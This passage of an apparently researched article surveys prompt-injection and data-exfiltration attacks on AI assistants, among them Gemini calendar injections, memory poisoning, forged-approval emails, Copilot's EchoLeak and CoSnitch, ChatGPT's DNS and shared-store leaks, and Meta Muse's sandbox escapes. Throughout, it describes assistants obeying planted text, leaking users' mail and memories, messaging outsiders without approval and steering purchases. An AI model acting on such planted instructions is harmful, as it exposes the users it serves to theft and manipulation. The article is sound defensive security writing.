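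Any approval step that relies on the conversation has this weakness. Approval works only if the user is answering the same question that the software is acting on, and here the attacker influenced the wording of both. On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. It is unclear from this whether Google also changed how Gemini interprets a "yes". TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users.

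### Why consumer services are especially exposed

An employer can limit who may write to an internal system, but a consumer mail or messaging service is useful largely because strangers can reach its users. An attacker can send the same text to a million addresses with little more effort than to one.

Accepting calendar invitations only from known senders offers limited protection. Google Calendar has a setting for this, but Google warns that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, and Nassi and colleagues think this discourages people from using it. They also point out that some attackers are people the victim knows, such as a spouse or boss who wants to find out where the victim is.

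Getting a message into someone's mailbox does not mean the assistant will read it, however. When a user asks a question about thousands of old emails, the software usually picks out a few and gives the model only those. Many systems do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software compares the embedding of the question, *u*, with that of each email, *v*, using the cosine of the angle between them:

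sim(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

If the model receives the five best matches, a planted email has to score higher than the fifth-best genuine one. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. Planted instructions with nothing added never made the top five. Adding about ten tokens, chosen by a computer search to raise the score, got them into the top five nearly every time on most collections. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question.

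The attacker still has to guess roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the service uses. A string built for one small model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues didn't test services that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results, either of which might stop the attack.

However, a planted email competes with fewer documents in a personal mailbox than in a collection of millions. In their tests on one employee's mailbox from the bankrupt energy company Enron, a much cruder method also got the planted email into the top five search results every time in three of four kinds of attack. The assistants in those tests ran on GPT-4o models, so their behavior after reading the email is weak evidence about current products. The retrieval result depends on the search software and should stay relevant longer.

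No such barrier exists when an assistant reads whatever is newest. Requests such as "What are my next events?" and "read my notifications" bring in the attacker's text because it arrived recently, regardless of what it says. ChatGPT tasks that start when a new email arrives don't require the user to ask anything. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim does nothing beyond using the product normally. Nassi and colleagues called their attack "1/2-click" because it requires the user to ask about their calendar, which most people do several times a day. They expected fully automatic versions to follow as assistants began to summarise incoming messages unprompted.

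Assistants that volunteer advice give outsiders another kind of influence. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated users choosing among three products, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six different models as the users. The seller of one product knew nothing about the user but could add hidden directions to the product's listing. These directions told the assistant to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps.

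In the three simulated environments, the share of users who chose the seller's product rose from 9.5% to 86.9%, from 15.9% to 62.8%, and from 27.0% to 60.6%. In the first environment, with GPT-5 also playing the user, directions that only kept the product in focus brought the share to 43.8%. Adding directions to connect it to the user's private details raised the share to 79.9%. The seller never saw those details. The assistant used them to argue for the product, and the user then agreed to the choice, so a permission check would have found nothing wrong.

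The largest of these gains probably overstates the effect. Without the seller's directions, the assistant in the first environment almost never used the private notes, so part of the gain may come from personalising the advice, which an honest recommendation could also do. The gain was smallest in the third environment, where the assistant already drew on the user's history. Real people may also be harder to persuade than models playing them. The study shows a way to steer an assistant's advice that developers should test for, but its percentages can't be used to predict how shoppers would behave.

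### How one injection can last

Most prompt injections stop working when the conversation ends. One planted in a calendar event can last until someone deletes the event, because the assistant rereads the text whenever it checks that part of the calendar. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into the stages that security teams use for ordinary malware, calls this persistence "retrieval-dependent" and notes that it is not guaranteed.

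Memory poisoning lasts longer, because many assistants save facts and preferences about the user and add them to later conversations. If planted text causes the model to save an instruction, that instruction reappears among the saved information about the user, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023 with their mock assistant. They reset it after an injection, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. It then read the poisoned note it had saved and came under the attacker's control again.

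SafeBreach did the same on the real Gemini. The earlier study's delayed instructions had failed to change long-term memory, apparently because Google guarded it more strictly, but the misdirected "yes" succeeded. In a harmless demonstration, Gemini permanently saved a false name for the user. The researchers also had it create a recurring task that read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Because the memory is tied to the Google account, an injection received on a phone could affect the same person's tablet or smart speaker. The user would have to find and remove the saved entry or task, because deleting the original message would not undo it.

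Companies are already trying something similar for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Clicking the button is meant to store a lasting instruction in the user's assistant to favour the company in later recommendations. A slight bias in future shopping advice is worth money to these businesses, and the user has little reason to suspect it.

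### Injections that contain no commands

The attacks so far all planted instructions, which defenders can look for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that as models learn to ignore planted commands, attackers will turn to plausible falsehoods. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if that claim is true, but not if it is false. A defence that disregards every outside claim would also disregard real approvals.

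Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. They ask the same five questions about an assistant's actions. An attacker succeeds by giving a false answer to one of them, for example by making a stranger's request look like the user's own.

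From this they derive a limit on any defence. Imagine two situations that look identical to the assistant after it has made every check available to it. In the first, the action is right. In the second, an attacker has forged the evidence and the action is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant acts on what it sees. It must be the same in both situations, so:

- the probability of carrying out the attack is *p*;
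- the probability of wrongly refusing the honest request is 1 − *p*.

The two always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training cannot help, because the model has no information that distinguishes the two situations.

David C argues that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's limit is different because it would apply even to a model with a perfect boundary, and equally to a human secretary.

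They also tested how easily a model accepts such falsehoods. An assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had permission to read and summarise mail but not to reply. When emails only claimed that the user had approved a reply, the assistant sent one in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second copy of the same model rewrite the emails after each failure, with up to 15 attempts in each of three parallel runs. This second copy succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by making the approval look like something the user had written earlier. The rewritten emails, without further changes, worked on three other models between 63% and 93% of the time.

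Two of Meta's injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at separating emails with false claims of approval from similar harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the classifiers saw only the email, and whether a claim of approval is false depends on what the user has approved. The low scores are still a concern for companies that rely on classifiers to catch the next attack, as Google did with the notifications.

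### Does the argument show that injection is permanent?

The arithmetic is sound, but its implications depend on how often an assistant faces two situations it cannot tell apart in practice. The experiment was designed to make this common. The assistant's only tool was for sending email, so it could not look in the user's sent mail for the message the attacker had forged. A real mail service could check that easily, because every genuine message from that account passed through it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that such indistinguishable situations exist in every deployment, and that a trustworthy check can remove them.

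The proof also allows only two choices, acting or not acting, whereas a real assistant can ask the user. The experiment's instructions told the model not to ask. The user's answer is evidence that the attacker does not control, provided that the question reaches the user in a form the attacker cannot alter. That condition failed in SafeBreach's attack. Users also lose patience with repeated questions, so an assistant cannot ask about everything.

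The theorem also leaves out the cost of each mistake. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests is a forgery, that falling for it costs the user $5,000, and that delaying an honest request costs $1 in inconvenience. Acting every time then costs an average of $5 per request, while holding every request for confirmation costs about $1. Holding them all is the better policy, even though the assistant cannot tell which request is forged. For requests to add a dinner to a calendar, where a forgery would do little harm, acting every time would be better.

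The argument therefore proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that an assistant acting alone on claims it cannot verify will sometimes be deceived, but not that a stranger's text can trigger every action the assistant is able to take. If the password-reset function sends links only to addresses the owner confirmed earlier, no email or chat message can make it send one anywhere else.

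One of the paper's experiments supports this. The researchers gave assistants an email thread that involved no attacker and contained two requests, one that the user had authorised and one to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped entirely and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. Much of the failure came from unstated limits, although the remaining 12% is a reason to enforce limits in code as well.

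The argument is strongest for tasks that depend on a stranger's word and that people would most like to hand over completely. Suppose a tenant receives an email, apparently from the landlord, giving a new bank account for the rent. Nothing in the mailbox can confirm the change, and if someone has broken into the landlord's email, even the sender's address will be genuine. A careful tenant would phone the landlord before paying. An assistant that pays the rent unattended has to hold the payment until someone makes that call, or it will sometimes pay a thief.

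## How private data gets out

A misled assistant that can only reply to its user can at worst give a false or biased answer. To do more harm, an attacker needs the assistant to have a tool that acts on the account or, for data theft, a way to send data out, which is one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

Private data can leak whenever it affects something an outsider can observe, such as an entry in a web server's log, so the attacker doesn't have to receive a message. Developers tend to guard the obvious channels, like outgoing mail, but researchers keep finding others.

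### Links and images in the reply

A web address can carry data, because when a browser requests a page, the site's server receives the address, including whatever follows the site's name, and usually records it. If an attacker misleads an assistant into writing a link to the attacker's site with a private detail at the end, anyone who clicks the link sends that detail to the attacker.

Images can leak data without a click. Most chat apps convert Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into formatted text and pictures. To show a picture, the app has to request it from its address, which sends any data in that address to the server. Willison describes this as a common form of exfiltration. The user may see a broken image or nothing at all.

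Some messaging apps do the same with ordinary links. Telegram and Slack preview links in messages, and the security company PromptArmor points out that a preview sends the same type of request as a click. Someone who talks to an assistant through one of these apps can therefore lose data as soon as the reply arrives. This can happen even if neither the assistant nor the app has a flaw of its own.

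Websites can limit what the browser loads with a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains that images and other content may come from. The browser enforces the list whatever the model writes, but the list has to cover every part of the app that can open an address. ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode with tighter restrictions. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had bypassed this mode with pop-up windows and reached the user's chat history. The pop-up escaped the confined area in which ChatGPT previews web pages. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September and that Check Point, the security company that found it, retested the fix.

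### Requests and messages the assistant sends itself

Many assistants can also open web pages themselves. They usually do this from the vendor's servers, so the browser's policy doesn't apply and security software on the user's computer can't detect the requests. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes one such case, known as ShadowLeak. Researchers at the security company Radware hid instructions in an email, and ChatGPT's research agent sent them data from the connected Gmail account. OpenAI has since patched the vulnerability.

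Blocking web access may still leave smaller routes for data to leave. ChatGPT runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no direct route to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that conversations and uploaded files could still get out through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. The lookup contains the name and can end up at a server run by the domain's owner, who can then read any data placed in the name, even if no web page loads. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

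If an assistant can send messages, an attacker can use it to send private data out directly, and a single message can carry a whole document. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude.ai that could reach past conversations and saved memories in a default session. If the user had connected other services, the attacker could also read files and send messages.

Leaks through messages are among the easier ones to control, because developers can limit the assistant to approved recipients or require the user to confirm a message before it is sent. But developers may overlook tools that send data without being labeled as messaging tools. Sharing a file with an outsider discloses the file's contents, and adding an outsider to a calendar event discloses the event's details.

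### Microsoft Copilot, from EchoLeak to CoSnitch

Microsoft offers one version of its Copilot assistant to consumers and another, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to organisations. Between June 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published four attacks on the two versions.

| Attack | Product | Intended for | What the victim did | Published | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Businesses | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
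| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Consumers | Clicked a link | January 2026 | Varonis mentions none |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Businesses | Clicked a link | June 2026 | Varonis mentions none |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Consumers | Clicked a link | August 2026 | Varonis saw no evidence of any |

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* traces the sequence back to EchoLeak, a zero-click attack found by the company Aim Security. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, which entered Copilot's context when the user asked about a related subject. Microsoft had two safeguards to stop data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but its filter did not recognise every way of writing a link or image in Markdown. A Content Security Policy also restricted where images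 could come from, but it allowed Microsoft's own domains, including a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The security company Varonis found the other three. In Reprompt, the hostile text was in a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site. Such a link can include a question for Copilot, and Varonis' *Reprompt* showed that Copilot would act on it as though the user had typed it. Microsoft's safeguards usually stopped Copilot from opening a web address without a reason, and could remove sensitive data from the address first. But the data removal covered only the first request. In a test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address the first time it opened it, but not the second. Varonis suspected that Microsoft had limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

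The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions. If one answer revealed where the victim worked, the next request could ask for something more specific. Inspecting the original link would not reveal what the attacker had taken. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

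Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar link that worked on the business product's search page, which covers an employee's mail, calendar and files. Microsoft again had two safeguards:

- The page turned any web code in Copilot's reply into plain text, so that an image address would appear as text and load nothing. But it did this only after Copilot had finished writing. While the reply was still appearing, the browser treated the code as real and requested the image at once.
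- The Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown domains. But it allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address it was given. Bing therefore relayed the data, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

Server-side request forgery means tricking a trusted server into fetching an address the attacker chooses. Varonis notes that this kind of flaw has been known for over a decade. The timing problem in the first safeguard has also been known for that long. The injected prompt made both flaws useful to an attacker. Both can be fixed completely, unlike prompt injection. Developers can clean the reply before the browser displays any of it, and can remove any allowed domain that fetches addresses for strangers.

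Varonis' demonstration extracted only the subject line of one email, but some services put login codes in subject lines. Varonis says the attack could also have reached calendar entries and files, which is plausible because Copilot searches with all of the employee's permissions.

For consumers, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) is the most serious of the four. It also began with a link, but it reached services outside Microsoft that the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. In one test, Copilot used its authorised access to Gmail to retrieve an email containing a password in plain text. To get the stolen text out, the prompt had Copilot encode it and put it in the address of a web page to open and summarise. A filter that looks for passwords may not recognise them in encoded form. Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18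 August 2026.

The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. Varonis says that the CoSnitch request looked the same on the network as a request for any other page Copilot opens, so a victim's employer would have had little to notice. Microsoft has logs of what Copilot did, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is stronger evidence than the fact that Varonis saw no attacks.

### A package store shared by ChatGPT accounts

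Data can also reach an attacker without leaving the vendor's systems. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a September 2026 Check Point Research report by Alexey Bukhteyev, describes a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts.

ChatGPT runs code for a user in a container, a sandbox that should be separate from everyone else's. The code often needs software packages from the internet. To avoid giving containers direct internet access, OpenAI had them download packages from an internal store running Artifactory, a JFrog product. Containers belonging to different accounts could not connect to one another, but they could all reach the store.

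The store also let containers attach small pieces of text or other data to the items in it, and any container could read what another had written. Check Point confirmed this by writing from one account and reading from a second moments later, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Data too large for one entry could go into several. An attack worked as follows:

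1. From their own ChatGPT account, the attacker left a task in the store.
2. The victim's session picked up an instruction to look there. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver it: a prompt the victim pasted in, a shared conversation, or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured).
3. The victim sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, and also carried out the hidden task with the victim's permissions and wrote the result to the store.
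4. The attacker's session collected the result.

The demonstration yielded email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (medianet, 2026) reports that the only sign was a label that appeared beside ChatGPT's answer after ChatGPT had read the mail.

After Check Point reported the channel, OpenAI confirmed it had taken that store out of service. Neither eSecurity Planet nor TechRadar mentions any real thefts. But medianet reports that, according to Check Point, the same internal service was involved in a later break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

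The attacker needed only a ChatGPT account, and no outside server received the data. A list of allowed websites would not have helped, because the containers needed the store to do their work. Read-only access would have closed this channel, since the containers did not need to write to the store.

### The limits of allowing only known addresses

EchoLeak and SearchLeak got past lists of allowed domains by sending data through a trusted server that passed it on. Data can also leak through a trusted service if anyone can open an account there. In 2025, Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that Claude's default network setting, "Package managers only", still let data out through Anthropic's own service for uploading files. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* used the same service. Because an attacker can receive the file in their own account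 at Anthropic's address, the software has to check whose account it is to stop the leak.

Anthropic set a stricter rule for web fetch, the tool Claude uses to read web pages. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the company's warning that using it with untrusted input and sensitive data "poses data exfiltration risks". To reduce those risks, Claude could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned. If a planted instruction told Claude to add the user's details to an address and open it, ordinary code would block the request because the altered address had come from neither source.

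In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a vulnerability in Claude that Ayush Paul had found: Claude could open links that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with another set of links. He wrote on the site that Claude had to identify its user by navigating to the right profile one letter at a time. Claude did so, which revealed to the site the user's name, home city and employer, all of which Claude knew from earlier conversations. Paul's server showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have seen nothing odd.

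The rule allowed every address Claude opened, but Claude's choice of addresses revealed the data to the server. A choice among *N* equally likely links carries log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among 26 links therefore carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, and a series of *k* such choices carries *k* times as much.

| Secret | Possibilities | Bits | Choices needed among 26 links |
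|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Six-digit login code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 5 |
| Any ten letters | 26¹⁰ | 47.0 | 10 |
| Any 16 digits | 10¹⁶ | 53.2 | 12 |

These are minimums. A login code takes five choices only if the model converts the digits into letters efficiently, and six if it gives one digit at a time. Paul's pages had 27 links because he included a hyphen, and the blogger dyb calculates that each request could carry 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the name, city and employer took about 30 requests, one per character, and came to at most 143 bits. An image address can carry far more in one request, but a slow channel is enough for names, codes and passwords. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, an earlier attack on ChatGPT, also sent data out one character at a time.

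Limiting the number of pages the assistant can open helps less than it might seem to. Three choices among 26 links can distinguish 26³ = 17,576 cases, which narrows a million possible login codes to about 57. A thief with five guesses then has roughly a 9% chance of success, up from 0.0005%. If the attacker puts 1,000 links on each page, two choices identify the code exactly.

Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, removed Claude's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. This makes the tool less useful, since Claude can no longer open a source linked in an article unless the user or a search supplies the address. dyb correctly objects that the assistant still chooses which addresses to open and that page content still influences the choice, but an attacker can now learn much less this way. An attacker with four pages in the search results could learn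 at most two bits from which one Claude opens first, and getting pages into search results is much harder than adding links to one's own site. To eliminate the leak, the assistant would have to choose which pages to open without the private data in its context.

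## Flaws in the ordinary software around the model: Meta's Muse

SearchLeak relied on two flaws that could have existed on any website, even one without a language model. An assistant reaches its users through apps, keeps them signed in with tokens and runs on servers, and all of these can fail in ways security engineers have known about for decades. The assistant's privileges make these failures more serious, because an attacker may get the user's mail, files and passwords for other services, rather than just the photos in a photo-editing app.

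An early example is a bug in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, that exposed users' prompts without any prompt injection. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure, reported it in December 2024. When a user edited an earlier prompt to get a new answer or picture, the app sent Meta's server a number identifying that prompt. Hodkasia changed the number, and the server returned someone else's prompt and the reply to it. TechCrunch reported that the numbers were easy to guess, so a program could have collected prompts by trying one number after another. Meta fixed the bug in January 2025 and paid Hodkasia $10,000.

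The server accepted any signed-in user's request without an authorisation check to confirm that the user owned the prompt, much as Instagram's recovery tool later failed to compare two email addresses. In 2024, the bug exposed people's prompts to a chatbot and its answers. In an assistant with a connected mailbox, the same bug could also expose private mail, because the assistant's replies quote and summarise it.

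### How Muse is built

Muse, the personal assistant Meta launched in September, shows how far careful engineering can limit such damage, because Meta planned for the model to fail. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that the team expected attackers to reach the assistant through the data it reads, and built the system to contain the harm. The main parts fit inside one another:

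```
Meta's server, shared by many users
  └─ one user's virtual machine
       ├─ runtime cell: the assistant, its browser, tools and files
       ├─ Sentinel: controls what leaves the machine
       └─ credential store: passwords and tokens
```

Each account's virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, runs the Linux operating system. Meta runs the assistant inside it in a container called a "runtime cell", because the assistant handles text from strangers. The container has its own files and can use only certain functions of the operating system. Someone with full administrator ("root") rights in the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. But the cell shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else in the virtual machine.

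Sentinel and the credential store run outside the cell, as do a set of models and classifiers that check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. Meta (2026) promised at launch that nothing Muse does would reach the internet without Sentinel's approval. When Muse tries to send an email, for example, Sentinel checks for an existing policy that permits it and asks the user if there is none, according to SiliconANGLE. Sentinel can also block the action.

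The assistant never holds the real token for the mail service. As Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, Sentinel inserts the token as the request leaves the machine. A misled assistant therefore can't reveal the token, but it can still misuse it. If planted text leads Muse to write to a stranger and an existing policy allows the message, Sentinel will attach the real token as usual.

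These protections do not keep the data from Meta. Muse has to send some of it out of the virtual machine to run the model, and Axios reported that Meta can use people's queries to its models unless they turn this off. Meta plans to release a "Confidential VM" before the end of 2026 that would prevent the company from seeing what happens inside a user's virtual machine. Such systems usually encrypt the virtual machine's memory so that the server running it cannot read it. This could help against a Meta employee or an attacker who had taken over the server, but not against someone who had broken into the virtual machine.

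In Muse's first three months, researchers and reporters described flaws in several parts of this design.

| Flaw | Made public in 2026 | What the attacker started with | What failed | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected dictation | 21 September | Malware on the user's Mac | Mac app | Sentinel and credential store |
| Exported system files | 22 September | An ordinary request by the account's owner | Control over which files could leave | Runtime cell |
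| Virtual machine escapes | 5 October | A Muse account | Barrier between the virtual machine and Meta's server | Not established |
| Findable chat links | October | DNS records | Secrecy of shared links | Privacy of chats nobody had shared |
| NebuSec's chain | 20 November | A malicious web page | Browser, Sentinel and kernel | Barrier around the virtual machine |

### A hidden setting in the Mac app

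On 17 September, Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can read local files, messages, notes and calendars if the user permits it. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who had worked at NASA and the US National Security Agency, disclosed a zero-day in it, meaning that the flaw became public before Meta had a fix. An attack worked as follows:

1. Malware ran under the user's account on the Mac. It needed no special permission from the operating system.
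2. The malware changed an undocumented setting that told Muse where to send speech for transcription.
3. When the user dictated something, the app sent it to the attacker's address, along with the token that controls the assistant.
4. The attacker used the token to give Muse commands.

The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) adds that malware could inject instructions this way, presumably by returning words the user never spoke.

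Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting from the public version, which suggests that developers had used it for testing. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs called the flaw a local privilege escalation, in which an attacker who already has access to a computer gains more control over it, rather than a remote exploit. Wardle confirmed that the fix worked but replied that a remote attacker could get that access by tricking the user. In a common trick called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message with instructions to correct the error by pasting a command into the computer.

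Both descriptions are accurate. An attacker had to get a program onto the Mac to use the flaw, but many attackers can do that. Malware running under someone's account can already do great harm, for example by copying documents or stealing the browser's login cookies, which would be a stronger defence of Meta's position. But the Muse token extended the attacker's reach beyond the Mac. Wardle's demonstration used a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan from it. The malware had no permission to do either, but the user had given Muse access to the phone.

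Columbus notes that the attack did not defeat the protections in Meta's cloud. The passwords and tokens for connected services stayed in the credential store, and Sentinel kept running. But Sentinel is much less useful against someone who appears to be the user. If the stolen token also let its holder answer Sentinel's approval requests, an attacker could have approved their own actions.

Muse had passed 2.5 million downloads by then, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Far fewer people had probably installed the Mac app, which was four days old.

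### Shared chats that strangers could find

In October, researchers found more than 6,800 links to shared Muse chats, some of them sensitive. *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the links came from passive DNS records and that Meta suspended sharing. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that finding the links took no hacking expertise.

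Many services let people share a document through a long, unguessable link, which works like a password. How well this protects the document depends partly on where the secret appears in the address. In an address like example.com/secret, an encrypted connection hides everything after the site's name. In secret.example.com, the secret is part of the name, which the visitor's computer looks up through DNS. Security companies collect these lookups in searchable databases, called passive DNS, to trace malicious sites. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, blames the hostnames of the shared chats, which contain the secret.

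ChatGPT's sandbox had also leaked data through DNS lookups, but an attacker had to make the software perform them. With Muse, a link that a user created went into the records as soon as somebody opened it. Developers can avoid this by moving the secret to the encrypted part of the address. They can also require people to sign in, so that finding a link doesn't give access to the chat.

The layers inside the virtual machine could not have prevented the leak, because the users had chosen to share these chats, though presumably only with particular people. Chats with an assistant like Muse can be more revealing than chats with an ordinary chatbot, since the answers may draw on mail, calendars and other connected services.

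### What one user's machine gives away

Late in September, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a flaw that could have exposed a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had submitted it through Meta's bug bounty, and Meta first rated it SEV-2. Technology companies commonly give more severe incidents lower numbers, so this is a serious rating. The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reported that Meta responded with clearer warnings to users.

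The description suggests that the protections around a single account failed. It does not show which inner layers failed, or that an attacker could have reached other users' machines. Even so, exposing one person's virtual machine could be worse than exposing any one connected account, because the machine holds data and credentials for all the connected accounts. Warnings may persuade some people to connect fewer services, which would reduce the loss from the next flaw.

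Peter James, a developer, reported what may or may not be the same problem. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (2026), he describes asking Muse to archive all the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive, which it did. The archive, 6.8 GB when unpacked, appeared to contain the complete file system of the runtime cell, including internal documentation, the assistant's memory files and logs from 113 of its sub-agents. It also contained SSH keys, which computers use to log in to one another. James did not establish whether the keys worked or what they could open.

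No one, including James, has demonstrated a container escape. One of Muse's messages mentioned one, but a model's account of its own system is weak evidence. The files came from the machine assigned to James and went to a storage account he had connected, which may be why Sentinel did not intervene.

The export could still help an attacker, because it included 18 files on how Meta sets up the cell, which someone could study for mistakes. The same request could also do direct harm if it came from planted text and the archive went somewhere a stranger could read it. Checking the files as they leave would be difficult, because little can be learned about the contents of a compressed archive without unpacking it. A more dependable precaution is to keep keys and internal material out of the cell, as Meta already does with the tokens for connected services.

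### From a web page to the credential store

NebuSec, a security company, published the most far-reaching of the known attacks on 20 November. It combined three flaws, which Cornelißen describes one by one:

1. Muse uses the Chromium browser for side jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs. When it exported a malicious page, a flaw in the browser let the page run the attacker's code inside the runtime cell.
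2. Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests. The code could therefore send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without triggering a request for approval.
3. A flaw in the Linux kernel let the code break out of the cell and gain root in the virtual machine. The attacker could then reach the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel itself, and send traffic past Sentinel's checks.

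NebuSec's attack did not spread from the virtual machine to the server running it or to other users' machines, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026).

The first flaw was in the browser, so the attack did not depend on the model obeying instructions in the page. An attacker might use prompt injection to get Muse to open and export the page, but a user could also trigger the attack by innocently asking Muse to save it. Once Muse exported the page, ignoring every planted instruction would have given no protection. Any tool that opens files from strangers needs security updates as quickly as an ordinary browser or document viewer does.

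Meta had taken extra care with at least one such tool. James found that Muse processes video in a second sandbox inside the cell, with no network access or special privileges. Video software has to interpret complicated files from unknown sources, which often causes security flaws. Browsers have the same problem but are harder to confine because they usually need network access.

According to Cornelißen, the researchers broke each layer of Muse's controls separately, and no layer made up for the failure of the one before. This reading is more useful than NebuSec's statement that each control worked as designed, which is hard to reconcile with Sentinel letting out requests it should have stopped.

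The cell wall, Sentinel and the credential store also relied on the same kernel, so a kernel flaw that gave an attacker root in the virtual machine would defeat all three. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker with code already running in the cell has a one in ten chance of finding a way past each protection. If the three could fail only independently, the chance of getting past all of them would be 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If the way past the cell wall is a kernel flaw that gives root, the other two fail as well, and the chance is one in ten. Three protections on one kernel may therefore be little better than one. Cornelißen suggests putting the control over outgoing traffic outside the virtual machine, where root inside it would not be enough to switch the control off.

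Keeping tokens out of the cell did provide some protection, because an attacker who stopped after the second step would have had the conversations and memories but not the credentials. The memories are valuable in themselves, though, and NebuSec could alter them as well as read them, which would have allowed the kind of memory poisoning SafeBreach demonstrated on Gemini.

After a theft from the credential store, the user would have to cancel each credential with the service that issued it. Services usually list the apps a user has approved through OAuth, but Muse also accepts API keys, which are easy to overlook. These are secret strings a user copies from one service and gives to another. Columbus points out that supplying one creates no OAuth grant, so a company that monitors only those grants will miss it. Many API keys also keep working until somebody cancels them. Cornelißen recommends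 credentials that expire quickly, carry few rights and cover only the accounts the assistant needs.

This was a laboratory demonstration. NebuSec says it reported the flaws and that Muse's team fixed all of them before publication. The Hacker News reported that, as of 21 November, Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes. NebuSec did not say in its account whether anyone had taken user data before the fixes.

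### Under the virtual machine

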